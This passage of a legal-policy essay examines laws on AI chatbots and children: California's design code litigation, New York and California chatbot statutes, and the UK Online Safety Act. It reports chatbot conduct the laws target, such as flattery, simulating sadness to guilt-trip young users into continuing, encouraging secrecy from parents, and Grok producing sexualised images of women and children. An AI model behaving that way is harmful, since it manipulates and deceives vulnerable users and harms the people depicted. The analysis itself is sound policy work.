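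*Snap My AI ICO decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, treats the case as a guide to writing better data protection impact assessments. That is a fair reading, since the decision covered only Snap's assessment.

### California's version goes to court

California's legislature unanimously passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Much of the wording follows the British code, but the Act is directly enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 100,000 Californian children who use a chatbot could cost its operator up to $250 million.

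California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act may not cover small companies. The law firm Wiley explains in *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026) that the Act covers only businesses that have more than about $25 million in revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make most of their money from selling or sharing such information. A new companion app might meet none of these conditions.

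NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022, before the Act took effect. It brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a provision in all its applications, not just as it applies to one company. In September 2023 a federal district judge blocked the entire Act with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends largely on who is likely to win the case. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

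A California law required companies to assess the impact of a service before offering it to children. The assessment had to cover eight matters, including whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and companies had to write a plan with a timeline for reducing each risk they found. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept the assessment requirement blocked in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* but lifted most of the rest of the injunction against the law.

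The state argued that a company could report on risks to children without giving an opinion on what is harmful. The judges tested that claim on the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material about them. To say whether this is a risk, the company must first decide which material about eating disorders harms children. It therefore has to express a view on a contested question, and the First Amendment protects the right not to speak. The company must also act on its view by keeping the material away from children, which the court regarded as making it a censor for the state. Keeping the reports confidential did not solve the problem, because the company still had to write them for the government.

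Such laws face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to pursue it. The court thought California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught families to use them, and relied on existing criminal law. It also cited a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union that the assessments would cover online mental health communities and news reports about teenage suicide, which some young people need.

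The judges said in the ruling that a duty to measure and disclose certain risks might be acceptable, and they left open whether California could require a narrower report on how a service collects sensitive data or uses design features to prolong use. A state could probably require a chatbot company to report how many teenagers talk to its product for more than three hours at a time. Reports on whether a chatbot's replies are harmful, such as its replies about dieting, are often more useful, but they look much more like the report the court blocked.

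Snap's assessment in Britain covered risks from processing data, which are also the focus of standard two of the British code. California started from similar language but added questions about harmful content, and those questions were the main reason its code fared badly in court.

### Too vague to enforce

The district judge blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, this time because she thought its definition of services "likely to be accessed by children" singled out speech by its content. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The definition lists six indicators, any one of which is enough, and some depend only on who uses the service, so a ride-hailing app could qualify without publishing anything. The judges lifted the block on the Act as a whole because NetChoice had not shown how the law would apply across all the businesses it covers, as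 a facial challenge requires.

They also lifted the block on age estimation. The Act lets a company skip this step if it gives every user the protections meant for children, and California had offered evidence of methods that need no extra data.

But the court kept the block on four restrictions on the use of children's data and on the ban on "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that undermine a user's choices. These provisions relied on phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing and "the best interests of children", which the court found too vague. Connecting a child with an abuser is obviously detrimental, but the judges asked whether sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings would also count. The reference to "a child" added to the uncertainty, since a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of just one. "Best interests" has a settled meaning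 in custody cases, where a judge studies one child's circumstances, but a company designing a product has to apply it in advance to every child who might use it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply such wording to chatbots. Lost sleep is one of the harms that teenagers describe in posts about Character.AI, and the effects of a reply vary from child to child. The British standard on detrimental data use might have fared somewhat better in an American court because it refers to demonstrated harms and to existing codes and advice, which California left out.

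The ruling took effect on 3 April 2026 and appears to be the latest in the case as of December. The Act now stands roughly as follows.

| Provision | Position since April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimate users' ages, or protect everyone as a child | In effect, though the challenge continues |
| High-privacy default settings | In effect |
| Clear notices, signs of monitoring, privacy tools | In effect |
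| Limits on collecting precise location | In effect |
| Impact assessments and plans to reduce risk | Blocked on free speech grounds |
| Restrictions on profiling and on detrimental, unnecessary or unrelated uses of data | Blocked as vague |
| Ban on dark patterns | Blocked as vague |

Wiley also lists the duty to enforce published policies as in effect, but the court said this duty was not at issue in the appeal, so the duty's status is less certain.

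The courts have mostly blocked the open-ended or process-based provisions, and most of those that survived are prescriptive. However, the rule against profiling children by default is fairly prescriptive and was blocked because its exceptions relied on "best interests". The rule on privacy settings contains the same exception, but survives at least partly because NetChoice didn't challenge it individually in its second attempt.

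NetChoice's victory over the impact assessments also removed a protection for its members. The Act had given companies 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue, but only if they had substantially complied with the assessment rules, so the court blocked this grace period along with the assessments. NetChoice argues that the legislature would not have passed the Act without the grace period. The Ninth Circuit sent that question back to the district court, which could still block the remaining provisions. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that California agreed to pause enforcement the last time the case went back and might do so again.

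Each side claims to have won. NetChoice, which calls the Act a "speech code", points out that five of the six provisions at issue remain blocked. In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in court, calls the decision a rebuke to NetChoice's overbroad litigation. NetChoice is counting the provisions it challenged, while EPIC is judging by the whole Act, which had been entirely blocked and is now partly in force. For a company planning its product, the list of provisions is a better guide than either side's account.

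### What later drafters can learn

Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, sees the decisions as guidance for legislators. She advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the Act, so she has reason to be hopeful, but the judges left usable instructions. A state can define risky data practices and product designs without mentioning harmful content, and it can ask companies for facts instead of opinions. If it forbids harm to wellbeing, it should say which harms count.

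States have followed this advice unevenly. Holland & Knight observe that the terms the court found vague also appear in other states' design codes, which exposes those codes to the same legal challenge. Legislatures have still kept passing them. ZwillGen's *South Carolina Enacts Immediately Effective Novel AADC* (2026) describes an expansive new code that took effect as soon as it became law. The safest response to the vagueness ruling is to name the features a company must build or avoid, as the newer chatbot statutes do. This gives companies fair notice but omits any feature that legislators did not think to name.

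### A code for AI, or enforcement of the old one

Other drafters have written new codes specifically for AI. In March 2025 the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights organisation that Kidron founded and chairs, published the *Children & AI Design Code*, a voluntary code for anyone who builds or uses AI systems that affect children. The code mostly sets out a process with nine stages: preparation, choosing the system's purpose, data, development, deployment, monitoring, transparency, complaints and retirement. At each stage, people with suitable skills and the authority to act have to work through a checklist. The finished system should meet nine criteria, such as being safe, fair and appropriate to a child's stage of development.

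The code suits chatbots better than a list of privacy settings does. It treats harmful content and activity as a risk in its own right, and it asks for monitoring after release, when a company can see how children use the product. The stage on retirement is also useful, given how upset some teenagers were when companion apps changed or closed. But the code depends on companies answering its questions "directly and in good faith", and because it is voluntary, it provides no remedy if they don't.

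5Rights Foundation's *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that the existing code already contains the protections British children need. It says that the code, applied to AI, can limit data collection, stop companies from profiling and manipulating children, and secure protective defaults. The problem, it argues, is "piecemeal enforcement". It cites the ICO's 2024–25 progress report, in which the ICO credited companies with some improvements, such as better default settings, but had not confirmed that any service met all fifteen standards.

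Critics of design codes doubt that fuller enforcement would be desirable. NetChoice says that codes like California's push companies to gather more sensitive data to work out who is a child, and that parents should make the decisions about their children's use of online services. The Ninth Circuit's answer on age estimation partly meets the first objection, since companies don't need to identify children if they give every user the same protections. For a chatbot, though, that could mean switching off memory by default for adults who find it useful. The second objection is weaker when parents never see their children's conversations with a chatbot.

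5Rights is probably right that enforcement would help, because in the My AI case the company improved its work once the regulator threatened an order. Enforcement would help most with memory, profiling, advertising and the sharing of conversations with other companies. It would do much less about a chatbot that keeps no records, shows no advertisements, and tells a lonely 14-year-old that her friends don't understand her. 5Rights's own AI code lists harmful content separately from privacy, which suggests that 5Rights also saw a risk that data protection alone would not cover.

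## Laws that prescribe how chatbots must behave

Since 2025, New York and California have each passed two laws that go beyond data protection to regulate chatbot conversations themselves, including when a company must interrupt them and, in the newest laws, what a chatbot may say.

### From reminders to bans

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to operators of "AI companions". According to the copy in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both when an interaction begins and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice at the beginning is required only once a day. These duties protect adults as well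 as children, so operators don't need to check anyone's age.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires operators to have and publish a crisis protocol, but its reminders reach fewer people. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Users the operator knows are minors always get one, plus a reminder every three hours that also suggests taking a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct, but SB 243 does not require operators to find out who is a minor.

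Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much longer law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. Operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). For apps, the phone's operating system will usually supply an age bracket. For a chatbot in a web browser, operators will need something like facial age estimation or an identity document, because the state's draft regulations don't accept a user's own statement of their age. An operator that keeps minors out must still check ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties.

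Operators that admit children have many more duties. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) requires default settings that limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and that turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. For 16- and 17-year-olds, memory can be on if the operator has effective controls to stop it from weakening other safeguards. Only a parent can change these settings, and nobody can if the child has no linked parent account. Operators must assess risks in writing before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and larger operators must later submit to independent audits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, and discouraging a child from taking breaks.

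One draft of SB 1119 would also have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, which is very close to a duty of care. The legislature dropped that requirement and kept the specific ones.

The dates in SB 1119 seem to leave a six-month gap. The law deletes SB 243's protections for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, neither law will require three-hour reminders or measures against sexual content for Californian teenagers during the gap. The crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

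New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, consists mostly of bans. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. They include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, flattery, personal opinions, encouraging secrecy, and promoting suicide or disordered eating. An operator can offer these features only after an approved age check shows that the user is an adult. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) observes that every user gets the child's version until then, so a company gains nothing by not checking which users are children. Until the state has its own rules on age checks, operators must offer more than one method, including one that works without government identification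 or keeps the user anonymous.

| Law | Start date | Who it protects | Age rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | All users | None | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for minors until 2027 | Applies to minors the operator knows about | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
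| California, SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Under-18s | Determine age or protect everyone | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; children who suffer actual harm can sue over most safety duties |
| New York, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Protect everyone until a check shows they are adults | Attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |

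Australia's rules for chatbots are in the Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code, an industry code that the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, administers under the Online Safety Act 2021. Fraser and colleagues consider the code strong on "locks and blocks", such as age gates and content moderation, and very strong on holding companies accountable. They think it should do more about harmful relationships between chatbots and users, the area where New York's new law is most demanding. They also complained that no regime combined all three approaches, but the later SB 1119 contains some of each. Australia has since enacted a general duty of care.

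### Features, procedures and bans

Each American requirement concerns the interface around the conversation, what the company does behind the scenes, or the chatbot's replies.

| Law | Interface features | Procedures | Bans on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours | Crisis protocol | None |
| California, SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is AI; three-hour reminders for known minors | Published crisis protocol; annual reports from July 2027 | Sexually explicit images, and telling minors to engage in sexual conduct |
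| California, SB 1119 | Time limits; memory and push notifications off; parental controls | Risk assessment, crisis protocol, audits | Fourteen kinds of behaviour |
| New York, 2026 | Twelve-hour limit on using personal information | Age checks, with prompt deletion of the data | The other features on the list |

An inspector can check most interface features with a test account and a clock. But clear rules fit unusual cases badly, as Kaplow found with speed limits. California's one-hour limit has no exception for a girl who begins to describe abuse in the 58th minute. The daily limit counts only time with chatbots under the same operator's control, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

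California and New York both have rules on chatbot memory, but only California's make an exception for safety. California's definition of memory leaves out information necessary for the child's safety, so an operator could probably keep something like OpenAI's safety summaries. New York forbids a chatbot to use what a minor said about their health, wellbeing or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Hochul presented this as protection for sensitive information, but the text has no exception for safety. If a minor mentions suicide on Monday, the plain wording would stop the chatbot from taking that into account on Tuesday. The attorney general might never enforce the law that way, but a cautious company could still switch off a safeguard like the safety summaries.

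Procedural requirements give companies more discretion. Under SB 1119, an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator can therefore provide the crisis line without notifying the parent at that stage. The law does not specify how many threats the operator's detector must catch or how many false alarms are acceptable. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't set a level of accuracy either.

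### When a ban needs judgement

Some bans target behaviour that is easy to recognise. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo for New York's 2026 law describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the users talking. An engineer can train a model not to do that. A ban on telling a child to hide conversations from her parents is also fairly easy to apply.

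Rules against flattery are harder to apply. SB 1119 restricts praise that is "excessive" and "disproportionate to the context", so a company has to know the context. "This is wonderful" may be kind when said to a 13-year-old about her first poem but harmful when said to a 17-year-old about his plan to live on 600 calories a day. New York's apparently stricter ban on "flattery or sycophancy" defines neither term, so someone still has to decide which compliments count.

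The same problem affects California's rule against encouraging reliance on a chatbot for emotional support. A reviewer who saw only the reply "I'm here whenever you want to talk" could not tell whether it encouraged such reliance. It is ordinary politeness when said to a girl who has had a bad day at school, but it may encourage the dependence that legislators were worried about when said to a boy who has just said he has stopped seeing his friends.

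New York's list of banned features also covers things that a good teacher might do. One is asking an unprompted question about the user's emotions that goes beyond a direct response. If a child asks for help with an essay and adds that nothing matters any more, "Are you safe right now?" might count as a direct response to the second remark or as an unsolicited question from an essay helper. Yet New York's 2025 law, which remains in force, requires companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. The list also bans suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional" human character, which on its face rules out playing a Roman soldier for history homework.

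In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who supports the law, calls it the strongest of its kind in the country. Both could be right, since broad wording makes a law both powerful and uncertain.

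In Kaplow's terms, a ban on flattery is largely a standard, even though the legislature has named the behaviour. The list of banned behaviours still helps companies more than an instruction to keep children reasonably safe would, because engineers can see which behaviours to test for, although the list doesn't define a passing result.

California and New York also treat occasional failures differently. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the listed behaviour. This is an obligation of conduct, so one bad reply does not prove a breach. New York makes it unlawful to provide the banned features at all. If New York teenagers sent a chatbot a million messages a day and one reply in 10,000 contained something a court would call flattery, that would be 100 replies a day. The law does not specify whether each is a separate violation, but if so, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million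 a day. A company could respond that a stray compliment is not a "design feature", the term the law uses, but no court has yet ruled on that argument.

Companies could also argue that the bans are too vague to enforce, as the Ninth Circuit held about parts of California's earlier design code. SB 1119 partly avoids this problem because its risk assessment covers severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child", not the reaction of one unusually sensitive user. The assessment might still face the free speech objection that stopped the earlier code, because it requires companies to give an opinion on what harms children. New York instead defined deception with reference to "credulous and unthinking minors". Federal courts in New York don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and the state's attorney general can issue regulations that make the bans more precise.

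### The three-hour reminder

The periodic reminder is the most precise requirement in these laws, and officials have given two reasons for it. It is supposed to correct a false belief, or to break up a long session, or both. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), presents the bill as a response to emotional manipulation, and the bill's basic notice is for people who would otherwise be misled. *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, an announcement reproduced by Flack Broadcasting, lists the recurring notice under "Interrupt extended use".

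Most users already know that a companion chatbot is not alive, according to Fraser and colleagues. A notice saying so can correct only those who are mistaken, probably including some young children and some people with psychosis. Even then, a person who is convinced that the companion is alive may not believe the notice.

Fraser and colleagues also describe two psychological theories, one that gives reason to doubt that reminders work and one that gives reason for hope. According to the Media Equation, language, interactivity and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger social responses automatically. If that is right, these responses don't depend on a false belief, and correcting such a belief won't stop them. According to the Media Evocation paradigm, the same cues can also lead people to reflect on what kind of thing they are talking to, and a well-timed reminder might encourage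 that reflection. None of the randomised trials described earlier compared people who saw reminders with people who didn't, so none of them directly tests either theory's implications for reminders.

A 16-year-old might talk to a companion chatbot every evening because it remembers her day and never seems bored with her. The reminder tells her something she already knew when she installed the app. It doesn't make the chatbot less available or less agreeable, or give her anyone else to talk to. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a law meant to reduce attachment is more likely to work if it changes what the model does.

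By OpenAI's figures, very few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, so most would never see the reminder during a conversation. New York's notice at the start of the day would reach them, but it wouldn't interrupt a conversation. Neither state defines a continuing interaction, so a boy who talks for two and a half hours, has dinner and talks for another two and a half might never trigger the reminder. California's reminder suggests a break, while New York's only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human.

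A chatbot can also contradict the notice. Under New York's 2025 law, an operator could display the required notice and then let the chatbot tell an adult that it is alive and misses him. The newer laws forbid such claims, but only to protect minors.

SB 1119 drops the three-hour interval for reminders. It requires a notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child, but lets the company decide how often. Children lose little from this, because the default one-hour limit would end their session before a three-hour reminder appeared. The limit also affects children who already know that the chatbot is a machine, and it may cut off a useful conversation, which a reminder would not do.

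The reminder is easy to implement and verify, and probably harmless for most people, which are decent reasons to keep it. However, someone describing suicidal thoughts might take it as a rebuff, and legislators who want to reduce dependence will need other measures.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

These duties apply to a company only if its product fits the law's definition, and the four laws use three definitions. New York's 2025 law covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant may do everything in the definition with a user who confides in it, but its maker can cite advertisements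 about spreadsheets and coding to claim the exemption, so the company itself creates much of the evidence about whether the law applies.

California's two laws share a definition based on what a chatbot can do. It covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The laws exempt a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. If some people turn to an assistant for company, its maker will struggle to show that it is used only for productivity, however it is advertised.

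Eichen and Leong expect SB 1119 to cover some general-purpose chatbots for this reason. The definition may also cover products that few people would call companions. While SB 243 was still a bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could apply to a bank's bot that helps customers manage stress, or to a "study buddy" that encourages students to persist.

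Even legislators have described the Californian definition as narrower than it is. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support, simulate relationships and meet social needs, but the statute contains no marketing test. A company could cite the committee to argue for a narrow reading, although the statute's wording favours the broad one.

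New York's 2026 law removes most of the doubt about whether general-purpose chatbots are covered. It applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, and it includes the 2025 definition of an AI companion as one example but omits the earlier exemptions. A research or productivity assistant is now exempt only if the operator offers it solely for that purpose and it cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will discuss almost anything, so they appear to be covered. The law would not apply to a coding tool that refuses to discuss anything except code.

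If the 2025 law exempts ChatGPT, the two New York laws give a teenager who confides in it a legal right to an assistant that won't flatter her or promote suicide, but not to one that refers her to a crisis line.

### Lobbying over the exemptions

Companies have tried to influence these definitions. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. According to the headline, Google is helping to write the laws "while pushing for loopholes".

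Business groups publicly argue for narrower laws. In May 2026, The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* argued that a draft of New York's second law would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools, and would "effectively ban minors" from using increasingly essential technology. The Business Council was right about the scope, since the final law still covers general-purpose assistants. It is less clear that the law effectively bans minors, because a company can offer them an assistant without the twelve features. But if the attorney general reads "flattery" and "personal opinions" strictly, some companies may decide that excluding minors is safer than trying to comply.

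In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry coalition opposed the bill unless legislators amended it but called it an important step in the right direction. The coalition also preferred negotiating with the legislature to facing a ballot initiative.

Campaigners see the same lobbying as destructive. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which supported New York's bill, claims that large technology companies "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in state after state. California's bill did become weaker in some respects. It lost the general duty, a provision for punitive damages, and a requirement for the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. The drafts do not record who asked for these changes, so they don't prove that the companies' lobbying caused them.

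The companies reasonably argue that a bank's help bot and a simulated girlfriend need different rules. But an exemption based on marketing would also exempt the general-purpose assistants that most people use when they want emotional support from AI.

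## The statutory duty of care and the UK Online Safety Act

The UK began with a general duty borrowed from workplace safety law, whereas California and New York list what a chatbot must and must not do. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". It owes a similar duty to customers, neighbours and anyone else its business might put at risk. Parliament passed the Act after a committee chaired by Lord Robens concluded in 1972 that Britain had too much safety law, most of it detailed rules for particular industries. The Act set a general duty above those rules and left employers to work out what that duty required.

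The usual meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal said the Board instead had to weigh the risk in a particular place against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and could leave the risk alone only if these were grossly disproportionate to it.

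Suppose a machine guard costs £20,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £15,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under *Edwards* the employer probably has to fit it, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The courts have never fixed a ratio, but if the guard would prevent only £200 worth of injuries, the employer can probably do without it. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

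### From factories to platforms

In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had worked on the creation of Ofcom, began to propose a similar duty for social media companies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A business that controls a place or an activity can owe a duty to protect the people it might hurt. Employers already do, and so do the occupiers of shops and theme parks.
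2. A social media company has this kind of control. It chooses the features, the recommendation system, the terms of service and the number of moderators.
3. Those choices affect how much harm users suffer.
4. The company can see the risks better than Parliament can, and its product changes faster than legislation.
5. Parliament should therefore require the company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and appoint a regulator to enforce the duty.

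Jeremy Wright was the minister responsible when the government adopted the idea of a duty of care in 2019. In evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026), he recalled choosing between that and a list of dos and don'ts. Woods and Perrin persuaded him that such a list would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

The claim about control is stronger for chatbots than for the platforms Woods and Perrin had in mind. Facebook decides how widely to spread posts that its users write, while OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's replies. The claim that design affects harm needs evidence for each product. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports it for attachment to chatbots, at least in adults.

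Graham Smith, a British internet lawyer, was an early critic of the comparison with physical safety. A severed finger is clearly an injury, and a guard that prevents it costs the employer only money. People disagree about which words are harmful, and the same post can hurt one reader and help another. A company that risks a fine for leaving a harmful post up, but not for taking a harmless one down, will tend to remove too much, to the detriment of people who wrote the harmless posts or wanted to read them.

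Woods and Perrin answer that the duty concerns the design of the system. A company can stop recommending strangers to children without judging anyone's words. That meets part of the objection, but a duty to keep eating disorder material away from children still requires someone to decide what counts. In 2022 ministers made a concession by dropping planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. The objection is weaker for chatbots because a cautious company doesn't delete anyone's post, but its chatbot can still refuse to help someone who needs it, such as the hospice patient writing a farewell letter.

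### Several duties in place of one

The government's 2019 white paper proposed a single duty of care. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead sets out separate "duties of care" in Part 3, each covering a particular kind of service and risk. Every service under Part 3 has duties about illegal content. Services that children are likely to use have further duties about content that is legal but harmful to children. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be fully implemented by mid-2027.

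The Act's duties concerning children apply in a fixed order. On an app where anyone can build a chatbot character and publish it for others to talk to, someone might publish a "diet coach" that praises users for skipping meals.

The company must first carry out an access assessment to decide whether children are likely to use the app. It can rule out access by children only if it has age checks that keep them out. Otherwise it must consider whether a significant number of children already use the app or whether the app is likely to attract them. Most companies whose apps are full of friendly characters would struggle to show that neither is true.

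The company then has to carry out a risk assessment. In a letter titled *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, Ofcom's head of online safety reminds companies to base the assessment on the regulator's register of risks to children (Griffiths, 2026). The company has to consider different age groups and how its features add to the danger. In this case, it might find that nobody reviews characters before publication and that the app recommends the diet coach to users who mention their weight.

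Section 12 then requires the company to take "proportionate measures relating to the design or operation of the service" to "effectively" mitigate and manage the risks identified in the assessment. The section lists eight areas where measures may be necessary, including the design of features and algorithms, content moderation, support for users and staff policies. The company might review new characters before publication, stop recommending diet characters to children and train its moderators to recognise them.

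Section 12 is stricter about "primary priority content", which covers pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The company must use systems "designed to" prevent children of any age from encountering it. This is still largely an obligation of conduct, but if the company identifies such content on the app, it must also use "highly effective" age checks unless its terms of service ban that kind of content for all users. The company could therefore ban pro-anorexia characters and avoid compulsory age checks on that ground, but it would have to enforce the ban consistently and keep its preventive systems running.

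As Griffiths explains, the company can adopt the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice or choose alternatives that meet the duties equally well, and it must keep records either way.

"Proportionate" limits a provider's duty in partly the same way that "reasonably practicable" limits an employer's. Under section 13, what is proportionate depends on the findings of the risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. A small provider of a companion app may therefore be allowed to do less than a large one, whereas an employer cannot normally use a small budget to excuse an unsafe machine. Section 13 also lacks the explicit weighting towards safety that *Edwards* gives to workplace law.

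Now suppose the character is kind and never mentions food, but a 14-year-old gives up her friends for it. The company's risk assessment must consider features that affect how much children use the app, so the company should probably record this risk and address it. However, the Act's most definite requirements concern harmful content, and none of the character's messages need contain any. Woods told the Lords committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as removing illegal content and checking ages. She had expected Ofcom to go further without being explicitly told to.

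The committee's chair also cited Ofcom research that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Wright suggested the harms may be multiplying as fast as companies deal with them, while Woods suggested enforcement has barely begun. Either explanation could be true, because nobody can observe what British children would have seen without the Act. The finding is still disappointing for supporters of the duty, and Wright himself thinks Ofcom could use the law more effectively.

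### Chatbots outside the Act

The Act covers services where users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is covered only if it is one of these services or part of one.

Ofcom first explained this in an open letter in November 2024, after people had made chatbots that imitated two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom told companies that an app where users publish their own characters is a user-to-user service, and that what those characters write counts as user-generated content. The Act appears to treat a bot as a user only when the provider does not control it, so what a company's own character writes may not count as user-generated content.

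Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Two ministers explained this gap to the House of Lords in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), describing the unregulated services as those that draw answers only from their underlying model and have no way to share content.

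These conditions have little to do with how dangerous a chatbot is. A teenager might ask two chatbots how few calories she can live on and get the same harmful answer from both. If one can search the web and the other relies on what it learned in training, the Act may cover only the first. A private companion chatbot with no web search is also more likely to fall outside the Act than a search assistant, even though it can be more absorbing.

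Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that many children could be affected. In its July response to a public consultation, the government maintains that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Growing up in the online world*, 2026). The services themselves are probably covered, since the leading assistants can search the web. Similarly, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under EU law in the summer of 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026).

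But the Act does not necessarily cover everything that a covered service produces. In an earlier article, the law firm Lewis Silkin reports Ofcom's view that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another. The duties on search services are also weaker. They require systems designed to "minimise the risk" of children encountering the worst content, whereas section 12 requires systems designed to prevent it.

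### What Grok exposed

In January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Grok was built into X, Musk's social network, so Ofcom could investigate X as a user-to-user service. *Non-consensual intimate images*, by the law firm JMW, notes that Ofcom could not investigate xAI. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* reports that Ofcom acknowledged it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok.

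The scandal showed that the legal position could depend on where someone used a model. An image that Grok made and posted on X was on a regulated platform. The Act might not cover the same image from a standalone app unless it was pornographic. Even then, the Act's main requirement for services that publish pornography is to check viewers' ages, which does not protect the woman in the photograph.

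Parliament dealt with part of the problem through criminal law. Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent became an offence on 6 February, and a further Act in April made it a crime to make or supply tools for producing such images. These specific prohibitions do not allow a company to argue about which measures are proportionate.

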